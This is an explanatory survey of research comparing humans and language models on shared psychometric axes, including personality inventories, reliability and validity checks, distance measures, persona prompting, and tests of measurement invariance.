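# Comparing humans and language models on common behavioural axes

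## How humans and language models can be placed on the same axes

Language models are computer programs that produce text. Researchers now give them many of the tests that psychologists wrote for people, including personality questionnaires, value surveys, games played for money and memory tasks. Because people and models answer the same questions, they receive scores on the same scales. These scales are the axes of a shared space in which each person or model has a position, so researchers can compute the distance between them. The scores of a person, group or model on these axes make up its behavioural profile.

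Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, which produces a base model. They then turn the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model through post-training, partly by rewarding some answers over others. Most studies test models after post-training, so a score reflects both the writing the model learned from and the behaviour its developer trained into it afterwards.

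The idea of such a comparison is older than the models. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked: "Will the interrogator decide wrongly as often" as before? People tend to remember this as a machine passing for a human. In Turing's first statement it is a comparison of two error rates, and the game between the man and the woman supplies the human figure. (Economists have since rebuilt it with choices about money, as a "behavioural Turing test".)

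A single error rate places every machine on one line. The computer scientist Aaron Sloman argued for a richer description in his 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Ball (2022), in *The Book of Minds*, quotes Sloman's description of that space as "not one-dimensional, like a spectrum, not any kind of continuum". Sloman proposed describing minds by their abilities and dispositions, and studying the detailed similarities between systems instead of dividing things into those with minds and those without. Researchers who compare models with people have adopted part of this approach. They use many axes, but nearly always human ones, and although Sloman denied that the space is continuous, measuring the distance between two systems treats it as if it were.

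### The axes

Every comparison requires four choices, any of which can change the result: the axes, the test method, the people used as the human reference, and the measure of distance.

Most researchers borrow their axes from tests for people. For example, the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) provide five axes. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, with 157 questions in all, and got 20 axes. Each axis stands for a construct, the unobserved quality that a test is meant to measure. Researchers infer extraversion, for instance, from a person's agreement with statements such as "I feel comfortable around people". Construct validity is how well a test measures its intended construct, and psychologists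 have spent decades checking this for humans. Whether that validity carries over to models depends on measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two populations.

Broad axes can hide differences. *The Distance Between Mars and Venus* (Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing, 2012), a study of personality in men and women, gives the example of extraversion, which combines warmth (higher in women) with dominance (higher in men), so the two differences mostly cancel. For the same reason, a model that was very warm and never dominant would score about average on extraversion.

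Some researchers therefore build axes for models from scratch. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares the models' scores on its own factors, such as boldness, deference and responsiveness, with their Big Five scores. The largest correlation, between boldness and extraversion, was 0.53, and the paper concludes that the two sets of axes measure largely different things. That may be right, but with only 25 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.17 to 0.76, so the data are also consistent with substantial overlap.

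Researchers can also derive axes from the data. In an odd-one-out task, people pick which of three things does not belong. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) draws on such judgements from 12,340 people. An algorithm turns a model's choices into a map on which similar things lie close together. Procrustes alignment then rotates and rescales one map to fit another as closely as possible, and the remaining mismatch is the distance between them. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) aligns humans and models in this way and finds that models differ in how far they are from people on dimensions such as time, animacy and emotion.

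### The way of testing

*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients* calls a comparison "species-fair" when people and models take the same test. This is a good principle, but people and models can be given the same questions in different ways. A person fills in a questionnaire from top to bottom and remembers the earlier answers. Shao and colleagues sent each question to the model as a separate request, with no memory of the others, and told the model to answer as an AI. If it refused or gave an unusable answer, they tried again, up to five times in total. Even so, 13.32% of the answers were still missing. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave no usable answer to almost 38% of its questions, while Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite missed only about 2%. Questions about extraversion and emotional stability were among those with the most missing answers. Some models' profiles are therefore based only on the subset of questions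 they answered.

Prompts also differ in whom they ask the model to answer as. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models and 45 questionnaires, using one prompt that leaves the respondent's identity open and another that asks the model to simulate a human. A persona prompt is more specific and asks the model to answer as a particular described person. Scores from these conditions measure different things, even when the questionnaire items are identical.

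Reliability is how far a test gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) treats repetition and rewording separately, which is useful because models are much more consistent when a test is repeated than when it is reworded. In the study by Shao and colleagues, a classifier that saw only a model's scored answers from a new run identified the right model 81 to 83% of the time, against one in nine by chance.

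Rewording a questionnaire can change how closely a model appears to match people. In *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, Andersen and Dichas (2026) gave six models a questionnaire that scores people on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They scored each answer by averaging the digits from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. When they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant the most agreement instead of the least, the distance between Google's Gemma 4 and the average Norwegian fell from 5.42 to 2.80. For Qwen3-14B it fell from 8.98 to 4.42. These are squared distances, but the drop is large either way. Andersen and Dichas average the two versions and say they cannot tell which is closer to the truth.

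They also included two attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer that catch people who tick boxes without reading. Three of the six models failed. Some of these had averages close to the human ones, because consistently answering near the middle of a scale gives an average close to the human mean, whatever the questions are about.

### The human reference

Researchers compare a model's scores with data from particular people at a particular time. Andersen and Dichas used 1,282 members of a Norwegian web panel from September 2021, who were slightly better educated than the country as a whole. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) takes its Big Five norms from people who took a personality test on a Berkeley laboratory's website in the late 1990s and early 2000s, so a model is human-like by that measure if it resembles those people.

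The same paper uses those norms to build two baselines. One guesses the population average for every person, and the other draws a random value from the population's distribution. Guessing the average predicts individuals better, with half the expected squared error of the random draws. But the random draws produce a more realistic population because they reproduce the human spread on each trait, whereas guessing the average gives everyone the same values.

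### The measure of distance

Suppose people average 3.5 on trait A, with a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of how much people differ) of 0.7. On trait B they average 2.8, with an SD of 0.8. A model scores 4.6 on A and 1.6 on B. Dividing each gap by the human SD puts both traits in the same units:

z(A) = (4.6 − 3.5) / 0.7 = 1.57

z(B) = (1.6 − 2.8) / 0.8 = −1.50

The plain, or Euclidean, distance follows from Pythagoras: √(1.57² + 1.50²) = 2.17 human SDs.

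This treats the traits as unrelated. Suppose that in people they correlate at r = −0.4, so that someone high on A tends to be low on B. The Mahalanobis distance D takes the correlation into account. For two traits,

D² = (z(A)² − 2r·z(A)·z(B) + z(B)²) / (1 − r²) = (2.47 − 1.89 + 2.25) / 0.84 = 3.37

and D is 1.84. It is smaller than 2.17 because the model departs from the average in a direction in which people themselves spread out. Being high on A already makes a low B likelier, so the low B is less of a further oddity. With a correlation of +0.4 the same two scores would give a distance of 2.80, since few people would then combine a high A with a low B. If the human scores follow a normal distribution, about 19% of people lie further from the centre than the model in the first case, and about 2% in the second.

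Andersen and Dichas chose the squared Mahalanobis distance (D²) for this reason. Averaged over the two scale orders, D² is 3.65 for Gemma 4's profile and 6.26 for Qwen3-14B's. With five axes, the average squared distance of individual people from their own mean is 5, so Gemma 4 is closer to the average Norwegian than a typical Norwegian is. A persona prompt describing a Norwegian respondent lowered Gemma 4's D² to 2.05. Andersen and Dichas report this as a move towards the human sample, but it is a move towards the human average, which most people do not match.

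Distances also grow with the number of axes. An earlier analysis of the American sample that Del Giudice and colleagues used found a typical difference between men and women of 0.44 SDs per trait. When Del Giudice and colleagues combined 15 traits, they found a D of 2.71, with only 10% overlap between the sexes. A distance on 20 axes therefore cannot be compared directly with a distance on five.

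Other measures ignore the level of the scores and compare the shape of the profile. A model that scores exactly one point above people on every trait has a perfect profile correlation with them, though the distance between their scores may still be large. Measures sometimes give opposite results. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compares how far human facilitators and the model Llama 3.1 8B stray from the preceding conversation. Humans strayed further on a measure based on sentence meaning, the model strayed further on one based on topics, and one based on weighted word counts showed no difference.

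### One respondent or many

The standard deviations in the worked example measure how much people differ from one another. Models have no obvious equivalent. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary a little or a population, with each answer coming from one member.

Repeated runs of one language model should not be treated as responses from different people. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports a model that gave the maximum rating on every trial with the word "only", although the researchers had set its sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to a level that many assume yields human-like variety. Its small variations on other trials were noise around one fixed judgement, whereas people's variations reflect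 real differences in interpretation. Sühr and colleagues also found that, without personas or a preset first answer, their models varied too little for the standard statistical analysis to run. Lin warns against counting repeated runs as separate subjects, because a thousand runs can measure one model's score under one prompt very precisely but add no information about models in general.

One way out is to treat each model as an individual, a single point to set against the cloud of people. The population is then a population of models. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how arousing or how concrete a word is, five times each. They split every rating into parts:

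rating = overall mean + word + model + (model × word) + noise

The "word" part is what all models agree on. The "model" part is a model's general lean, such as rating everything high. The combination of model and word is how a particular model rates a particular word after accounting for both, and it explained 16.9% of the variation on average, against 32.1% for the shared view. So models have something like stable individual differences, at least in word ratings. The evidence for such differences is weaker on a personality inventory. According to *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026), people's scores differ mostly because their traits differ, whereas models' scores differ mostly because some models lean more than others towards one end of the scale.

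Another option is to treat the model as a simulator of many people. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) recommends this view, describing models as systems that role-play personas. The model then has no single position on the axes. Persona prompts create a population, and researchers compare its distribution with that of the human sample. Nothing about the model itself seems to settle which view is correct. The essay *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* points out that a model can be copied and run in parallel, a difficulty that does not arise with human subjects. Researchers can choose the unit of analysis that fits their claim.

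### Three meanings of "human-like"

The weakest claim is that a model behaves like people on average. This is useful to know, but a model can match the human average by giving answers near the middle of the scale, as the inattentive models in the Norwegian study show.

The evidence is mostly against the stronger claim that models, or simulated people, show the same spread as humans. Shao and colleagues found that their models' scores on four of the Big Five traits were generally higher than people's and closer together. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports a similarly narrow cluster for willingness to take risks. One could object that a handful of models could not be expected to cover the human range.

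In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 personas built from 26 attributes and compared their answers on a 44-question Big Five inventory with those of 2,058 real people. They measured coverage, the share of real people who have at least one simulated persona close by, where "close" depends on how tightly real people cluster at that spot. Coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage, but its personas varied in only about 7 independent directions around a typical point, compared with about 14 for humans, and adding personas barely helped. Mixing models may not help either. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a task in which people list words that begin with a given letter. Many models produced a plausible number of words on average, but none matched the variety of human answers, and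 neither did a simulated group in which each participant came from a randomly chosen model.

The strongest claim is that the same process produces the behaviour in humans and models. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) cautions that similar choices do not establish this, because several theories can predict the same choices. It also holds that different choices imply different mechanisms. This seems too quick, since two people can weigh options in the same way and choose differently because they have had different experiences. For claims of a shared process, Lin asks for direct evidence from experiments that disable or alter parts of a model and check whether its behaviour changes as the theory predicts. Errors are an easier source of clues. In the "Reversal Curse", a model that has learned that A is B fails to work out that B is A. *Language models are different from humans, and that's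 okay* cites this as a sign that models store knowledge by a rather different mechanism from ours.

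## Personality inventories given to language models

The Big Five is psychologists' most widely used summary of how people's personalities differ. It comes partly from the lexical hypothesis, which goes back to Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and holds that the differences people care about most end up as single words in their vocabulary. When psychologists had people rate themselves and others on long lists of adjectives, the adjectives tended to fall into five groups, with ratings in each group rising and falling together. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves energetic and bold, and extraversion is the name for what these ratings share. Agreeable people are kind, trustful and cooperative, and conscientious people are orderly and hardworking. Neuroticism covers anxiety, irritability and low mood (some inventories score its opposite, emotional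 stability). Openness covers curiosity and imagination.

An inventory turns these traits into numbers by asking for ratings of short statements, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Suppose someone gives 4 to "I am the life of the party", 5 to "I feel comfortable around people" and 2 to "I don't talk a lot". The last statement describes an introvert, so its rating counts in reverse, as 6 − 2 = 4. The extraversion score is the average of the three:

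(4 + 5 + 4) / 3 = 4.33

Real inventories use more statements. The IPIP-NEO has 300, or 60 for each trait, and the shorter Big Five Inventory (BFI) has 44.

### Making many respondents out of one model

Psychologists check an inventory by looking at how scores vary across hundreds of people. A language model that answers once gives only one profile, which is not enough to calculate correlations. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) varied the prompt to get multiple profiles. They later extended the work to 18 models and published it in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*.

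Each prompt told the model to answer in a way that matched a short biography, such as that of a person who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. The prompt then gave an introductory phrase (such as "Thinking about the statement"), the statement itself and the rating scale. The researchers used 50 biographies, five introductory phrases and five wordings of the scale, for a total of 1,250 combinations. With each combination, every model answered the 419 items in both inventories and a set of related questionnaires, giving 523,750 answers per model. Because every test used the same combinations, the researchers could pair a biography's extraversion score on one inventory with its score on the other.

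For Google's PaLM models, the researchers took the most probable of the possible ratings as the answer. They restricted the other models' output to the permitted options. They gave the models each statement separately. *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits* (St John's College, Cambridge) explains that they did this because earlier researchers had entered whole questionnaires at once, and each answer then built on the previous one.

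### Reliability and validity

Serapio-García and colleagues measured reliability as internal consistency, which is how well the answers to the statements about one trait agree with one another. The usual measure is Cronbach's α. For a scale of k items,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances and α is 0. If the answers rise and fall together from one prompt to the next, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum and α approaches 1. The researchers also computed two related measures, Guttman's λ6 and McDonald's ω, and required all three to reach 0.70. This was sensible because the measures can disagree. On conscientiousness, the base model PaLM 62B had an α of −0.55 and an ω that rounded to 1.00.

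They then checked three kinds of validity. Convergent validity requires two tests of the same trait to agree, so a model's extraversion scores on the IPIP-NEO and the BFI should correlate at 0.60 or more. Discriminant validity requires the same-trait correlation to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. GPT-4o passed, with an average same-trait correlation of 0.90 and an average different-trait correlation of 0.42, a gap of 0.48. However, 0.42 is high given that the Big Five are only weakly related in people.

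| Models | Cronbach's α, IPIP-NEO | Same-trait correlation | Gap to other traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six base models | −0.63 to 0.67 | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.01 |
| Three small post-trained models (7 or 8 billion parameters) | 0.29 to 0.93 | 0.28 to 0.69 | 0.09 to 0.23 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 to 0.95 | 0.82 to 0.84 | 0.28 to 0.29 |
| Seven other post-trained models, including Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o | 0.81 to 0.98 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.40 to 0.51 |

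Post-training accounted for most of the difference between models. The same-trait correlation was 0.00 for the base model Llama 2 70B and 0.80 for its post-trained version, Llama 2-Chat 70B. Larger size improved results only among post-trained models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) counts eight of the 18 models as having high reliability and validity. Serapio-García and colleagues also gave eight models a favourable overall rating, though one of them, Llama 2-Chat 13B, missed the threshold for separating the traits.

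Criterion validity is the extent to which scores relate to other qualities as they do in people. For instance, agreeable people tend to be less aggressive, and open people more creative. The researchers gave the models 11 further scales covering mood, aggression, values and creativity. Flan-PaLM 540B's conscientiousness scores correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement, 0.73 with valuing conformity and 0.59 with valuing security, in line with the human pattern. Most base models failed these checks. The scales are a rather weak outside check, because all 11 are also questionnaires and the same model answered them under the same biographies.

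### Setting the traits by prompt

The researchers next tried to set the traits deliberately. They added adjectives from a list of 104 to the biographies, with qualifiers that produced nine levels. A prompt for slightly low extraversion described someone as "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent", and the top level used "extremely" with the opposite adjectives. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. Flan-PaLM 540B's median extraversion score rose from 1.07 at the lowest level to 4.98 at the highest, almost the entire scale. Mistral 7B Instruct's scores moved by only 0.78 points on average.

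Setting all five traits at once was harder than setting one. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness went from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt targeted only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it also specified the other four. The best models, Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, still moved each trait by at least 2.5 points on average.

The more interesting test used ordinary writing, since a model told to be silent and timid can be expected to disagree with statements about enjoying parties. The largest model in each of four families wrote social media posts under the same 2,250 prompts, and a separate program that estimates personality from text rated the posts. Inventory scores and text ratings correlated at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

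This is better evidence than agreement between two questionnaires, but the models were not tested the way people are. They were told to be extremely talkative before they filled in the inventory and again before they wrote a post, while human participants get no such instruction. A model that follows instructions well would therefore show a high correlation.

### Whose personality the correlations describe

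A similar worry applies to the whole design, because the "respondents" are prompts. A model's score under a given prompt has three parts:

score = the model's average + the effect of the prompt + error

Correlations subtract the average and α depends only on variances, so neither would have changed if GPT-4o had scored half a point higher on agreeableness under every prompt. The validity checks therefore test how prompts change its scores, and do not test the claim that GPT-4o is an agreeable model, which is about its average score.

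Most of the biographies mention pets, food and jobs, but some practically state a trait. One person is "usually very shy" and has trouble getting along with family. Another is known for being organised, and another has depression and anxiety and rarely goes out. A model that understands these sentences will give the shy person a low extraversion score on both inventories. It can do this without any level of extraversion of its own, because it can learn from text how shy people describe themselves. The 1,250 combinations also come from only 50 biographies, so they contain much less independent information than answers from 1,250 people would.

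Serapio-García and colleagues are open about what they measured. They call the traits "synthetic" and limit their claim to the outputs of some models under specific prompts. Their defence of the design is that some controlled variation was necessary, since nobody can compute a correlation from one score per model. They prefer biographies to repeated runs of one prompt because the same biographies can link a model's scores across tests, while the changes of wording show whether the results survive small edits. They also decided against a conventional factor analysis as a main check, partly because duplicated biographies do not vary in the way that separate individuals do. As for what the scores mean, Serapio-García told St John's College that a chatbot "can tell you that it's very agreeable but behave aggressively" under the same prompts. (Whether questionnaire answers predict conduct is a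 separate question with its own studies.)

This seems a good answer for the paper's claim that some models can keep up an assigned personality across different tests. The paper suggests that the abilities behind following instructions and understanding language also produce these results, and the base models' failure fits that explanation.

The study contains some evidence about the models' own leanings. All 18 models received the same biographies, so differences between their averages must come from the models. Llama 2 and Mixtral models with post-training scored higher than their base versions on extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness, and lower on neuroticism. Part of that difference may only reflect the base models' almost random answers. This problem does not affect the Flan-PaLM models, which all had post-training. Their median BFI agreeableness rose with size,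 from 3.33 to 3.67 to 3.89, and median neuroticism fell from 2.75 in the smallest model to 2.38 in the largest.

### Profiles without an assigned biography

A more direct way to study a model's own profile is to leave out the biography and treat each model as one individual. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* takes this approach, which it describes as the usual practice.

In a personality study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, Sophie Körner, Sarah Osterholz and Boris Egloff questioned seven models in German, ten times each, and compared them with 70 people. The models ranged from small open ones such as Phi-3 and Orca 2 to ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. According to Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, the models gave fairly stable descriptions of themselves and rated themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the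 people did.

The models and people also answered open questions about their interests, their hopes and how they behave under stress. Ten human raters and six chatbots judged the resulting texts, 70 from models and 70 from people. The human raters scored the models' texts higher than the human texts on every trait they assessed, most of all on emotional stability, so the pattern also appears in open answers. However, the raters could tell whether a model or a person had written a text 83% of the time, and their ideas about chatbots may have influenced their judgements. The 70 model texts also come from only seven models.

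Shao and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2. They ran their seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, five times in each language. They measured the Big Five with a 50-item inventory and compared the models with 603,322 people who had filled it in online. The models differed most from people on conscientiousness and emotional stability, where they generally scored higher, and least on extraversion.

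The other questionnaires gave similar results. Most models scored high on concern for fairness and on avoiding harm, and low on social dominance (a preference for some groups ranking above others), making excuses for unethical behaviour and sadistic impulses. There were clear exceptions, such as Kimi-K2, which had the highest scores for dominance and for opposing equality. Models from the same developer did not always share a profile. The two Claude models were nearly identical, but Gemini-2.5-Flash and its Lite version were far apart.

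Across studies, language models tend to score high on agreeableness and low on negative emotion, usually with high conscientiousness and often with high openness. Extraversion scores are less consistent. This pattern may be fairly recent. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review, reports that early models scored above human averages on scales for the "Dark Triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. More advanced models usually combine high openness and agreeableness with low neuroticism.

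Shao and colleagues think the common profile reflects how developers train and deploy models, which is plausible. Developers reward helpful, calm and considerate answers, and an assistant trained on such rewards would probably agree that it sympathises with others and rarely gets upset. But a person trying to make a good impression would give similar answers, so the profile could also reflect a bias towards answers that look good. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about the inventories' factor structure and about biases in how models answer.

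### How much language changes the scores

When Shao and colleagues switched the language from English to Chinese, the models' scores on extraversion, loyalty, authority, purity and dominance tended to rise, while their scores on agreeableness, emotional stability, openness and fairness tended to fall. GPT-5.4's scores changed least, and those of both Gemini models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 changed more.

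Each model's profile kept mostly the same shape in translation. A classifier trained on the English answers identified the model from its Chinese answers up to 78% of the time, and up to 73% in the other direction, somewhat below its accuracy within one language. Körner and colleagues also found the agreeable, conscientious and stable profile in German, using mostly different models.

Some of the apparent language effect may come from missing answers. The models left 17.16% of the questions unanswered in English and 9.48% in Chinese, and Kimi-K2 left 34.06% and 6.45%. Trait scores use only the answered questions, so Kimi-K2's English and Chinese scores are partly based on different questions. A model that skips statements about feelings in only one language can seem to have a different personality in that language, even if it rates the remaining statements the same way in both.

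### Question order, wording and conversation history

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues presented the most detailed study of stability, PERSIST, at a 2026 conference in *Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*. They collected more than two million responses from open models with one billion to 685 billion parameters, and added two Claude models for one experiment. (The abstract counts 25 models, but the methods section lists 29.) The models answered the BFI and a Dark Triad questionnaire one question at a time, normally with the earlier questions and answers still in the conversation.

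In the main experiment, the researchers shuffled the questions into 250 orders. They set the sampling temperature to 0 so a model always gave its most likely answer, and the variation came from question order rather than chance. Larger models were more consistent, but even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

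The standard deviation of 0.3 is for single questions, and a BFI trait score averages eight to ten of them. For a nine-question trait, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.3 / √9 = 0.1 if the answers shifted independently, and 0.3 if they all shifted together. People differ by roughly 0.7 on such traits. Reordering would therefore rarely turn a very agreeable large model into a disagreeable one, but it could easily change which of two similar models scores as more agreeable, since models lie closer together than people do. Smaller models varied more, so even their broad profiles are less reliable.

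Tosato and colleagues also tried several changes that might have been expected to steady the answers:

- **Reasoning.** Letting a model reason step by step before answering generally made its answers vary more. The models were mostly more certain of each individual answer, but different runs produced different justifications and ended at different ratings.
- **Conversation history.** Keeping the earlier questions and answers in view could greatly increase the variation, mainly in small models. This supports the decision by Serapio-García and colleagues to present each statement separately, although real conversations do have a history.
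- **Questions adapted to AI.** The researchers replaced statements that assume a human life. "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied about as much as before, so odd questions alone do not explain the instability.

Rewording had a less uniform effect. The researchers prepared 100 paraphrases of every question. Paraphrasing caused significantly more variation than shuffling in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but the difference was not significant in the 19 smaller ones. Four is a small number, but the result is a reason not to assume that larger models answer more consistently. Shao and colleagues compared two versions of their instructions and also found uneven effects. The GPT-5.4 models' answers changed little, and across all models, answers to the moral questionnaire changed more than answers to the others. They collected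 the two sets of answers about two months apart, so updates to the models could account for some of the change.

An explicit persona can move the scores much further than rewording can. In PERSIST, personas based on antisocial personality disorder and schizophrenia lowered scores on desirable traits and raised scores on undesirable ones, while a teacher persona did the opposite. The agreeable profile is therefore a default that a user can override with a few sentences. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models lack the "architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour. Questionnaires are weak evidence for that claim, particularly since larger models were steadier and people also change some of their answers when they retake an inventory.

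Stability over longer periods is less clear. In 2024, *Personality testing of large language models* reported a prosocial profile and limited stability over time. Shao and colleagues found high consistency across five runs, but they collected those runs within about a week in April 2026. A developer can also update a model between two tests without changing its name, so differing profiles may come from two different models.

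## Whether an inventory measures the same thing in models and people

In 20 repeated tests reported in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 rated its own conscientiousness at an average of 4.69 out of 5, compared with a human average of 3.55. The gap is about 1.6 human standard deviations, but it reflects a difference in conscientiousness only if a given rating corresponds to the same amount of the trait in GPT-5 as in a person. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare two countries or age groups, and they check for it with a statistical model of how traits produce answers.

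### The measurement model

The usual model is

x = τ + Λξ + ε

Here x is the list of a respondent's answers and ξ (xi) is the respondent's level on each trait, which nobody can observe directly. Λ (lambda) is a table of loadings. Each loading is how many points an answer rises when a trait rises by one unit. τ (tau) holds the intercepts, the average answers of respondents whose traits are all at zero, and ε (epsilon) is error, everything else that affects the answers.

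Researchers estimate the loadings with factor analysis, a method for finding a few unobserved traits that would explain why some answers rise and fall together. In a confirmatory factor analysis, they decide in advance which questions belong to which trait and check how well that arrangement fits the data.

The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. If F is the distribution of answers and g is the group a respondent belongs to, a test is invariant when

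F(x | ξ, g) = F(x | ξ)

In other words, once the trait level is known, the group provides no further information about the answers. Researchers usually test this in steps, each stricter than the last:

| Level | What must be equal in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which trait | The general structure of the answers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How traits relate to other things |
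| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average trait levels |
| Strict | Also the error variances | The spread of raw scores |

For example, suppose the statement "I finish what I start" has a loading of 0.8 in both people and models, but an intercept of 3.0 in people and 3.6 in models. A person and a model both have a conscientiousness of ξ = 0.5. Leaving out error, their answers are

person: 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4

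model: 3.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 4.0

The model scores 0.6 points higher although the two are equally conscientious. Using the human intercept to estimate the model's conscientiousness from its answer would give ξ = (4.0 − 3.0) / 0.8 = 1.25, two and a half times the true value. Adding more questions would not fix this if their intercepts differed in the same direction.

Lin therefore asks for scalar invariance before anyone interprets a difference between human and model averages. (For ratings from 1 to 5, the equivalent is threshold invariance, which requires respondents in both groups to move from one rating to the next at the same trait levels.)

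### Factor structure in models

Sühr and colleagues first gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a 50-question Big Five inventory and compared their answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken it online. For each respondent they calculated an "agree bias", which is the average score on statements that describe a trait minus the average on statements that describe its opposite, with the second set reverse-scored. Someone who answers consistently gets about 0, and someone who strongly agrees with everything gets 5 − 1 = 4.

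The average agree bias in people was close to 0. GPT-4 had a bias of 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had 1.5, so they often agreed with both a statement and its opposite. GPT-4's bias was larger than that of 89% of people, which is high but within the human range.

The second experiment used the BFI-2, a 60-statement inventory. The researchers collected 100 completed questionnaires from each model in each of several conditions, varying the answers with short personas or a preset first answer. In human data, the answers form five groups that match the Big Five, and each statement and its reverse load in opposite directions. None of the models reproduced this pattern in any condition, though GPT-4 partly separated statements from their reverses.

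The confirmatory analysis is harder to interpret. One common measure of fit, the CFI, should be at least 0.95. With a single factor for each trait, GPT-4 averaged 0.78 when it could see its earlier answers and people averaged 0.79, so this structure fitted both badly. When the researchers divided each trait into its three narrower parts (extraversion, for instance, into sociability, assertiveness and energy), the human figure rose to 0.90 and GPT-4's fell to 0.55. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brings human data to an acceptable fit or very close to it, but the same analysis produced no solution for any of the models' data.

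Cronbach's α was 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.94 for Llama 2. Answers can correlate for reasons unrelated to the trait, so a high α is not enough to show that an inventory measures it.

Sühr and colleagues conclude that the BFI-2 is not measurement invariant between people and these models. They did not compare loadings or intercepts, because that requires an acceptable fit within each group first, and a hundred questionnaires is a small sample for a 60-question analysis. But their conclusion seems right for these models, because the models' answers did not show the five-factor pattern, which is the first requirement for invariance.

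Newer models do better on that step. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave models information about real people, such as their earlier survey answers, and asked the models to answer as those people. In one of the two datasets, Gemma-4-31B's answers reproduced the five groups of questions found in human answers, whatever kind of information it received. DeepSeek V4-Flash's answers did so with three kinds of information and Qwen 3.5 Plus's with only one. But loadings were not equal in any comparison between humans and models. They differed significantly for more than half of the questions and were often stronger in the models. One possible reason is that a model told that someone is anxious will answer every question about anxiety accordingly, whereas real people are less consistent.

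Personas do not always make a model's traits correlate the way people's do. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, compared GPT-4 Turbo with 111 Italian students on a ten-question inventory. They calculated the correlations among the five traits in each group and measured how similar the two sets were. The similarity was 0.37 when they asked the model to answer as an Italian student and 0.08 when they described a particular student, although these personas did make the answers more varied. Each set contains only ten correlations, so both figures are imprecise.

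Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* that these tests are too strict. Personality inventories often fail them across human cultures, and one widely used inventory has the same general structure across cultural groups but different thresholds. They also argue that a pass-or-fail test cannot show whether simulations are improving, and prefer to check whether simulated traits change with age as human traits do. Their approach is reasonable for tracking progress, but it does not make a difference in average scores easier to interpret. Psychologists who compare cultures with a non-invariant test have the same difficulty.

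### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* uses no factor analysis, because it treats each of its 17 models as one individual. The researchers used three established questionnaires: the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They asked each question separately and repeated every test five times.

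They measured reliability as the share of answers that stayed the same after a change to the test:

- **Rewording the questions.** Most models were about as consistent as the 150 Americans who answered both versions. The smallest Gemma 3 models fell below the human range on the racism scale.
- **Changing the final punctuation.** Replacing "Your answer:" with "Your answer?" left at least 75% of answers unchanged in most cases.
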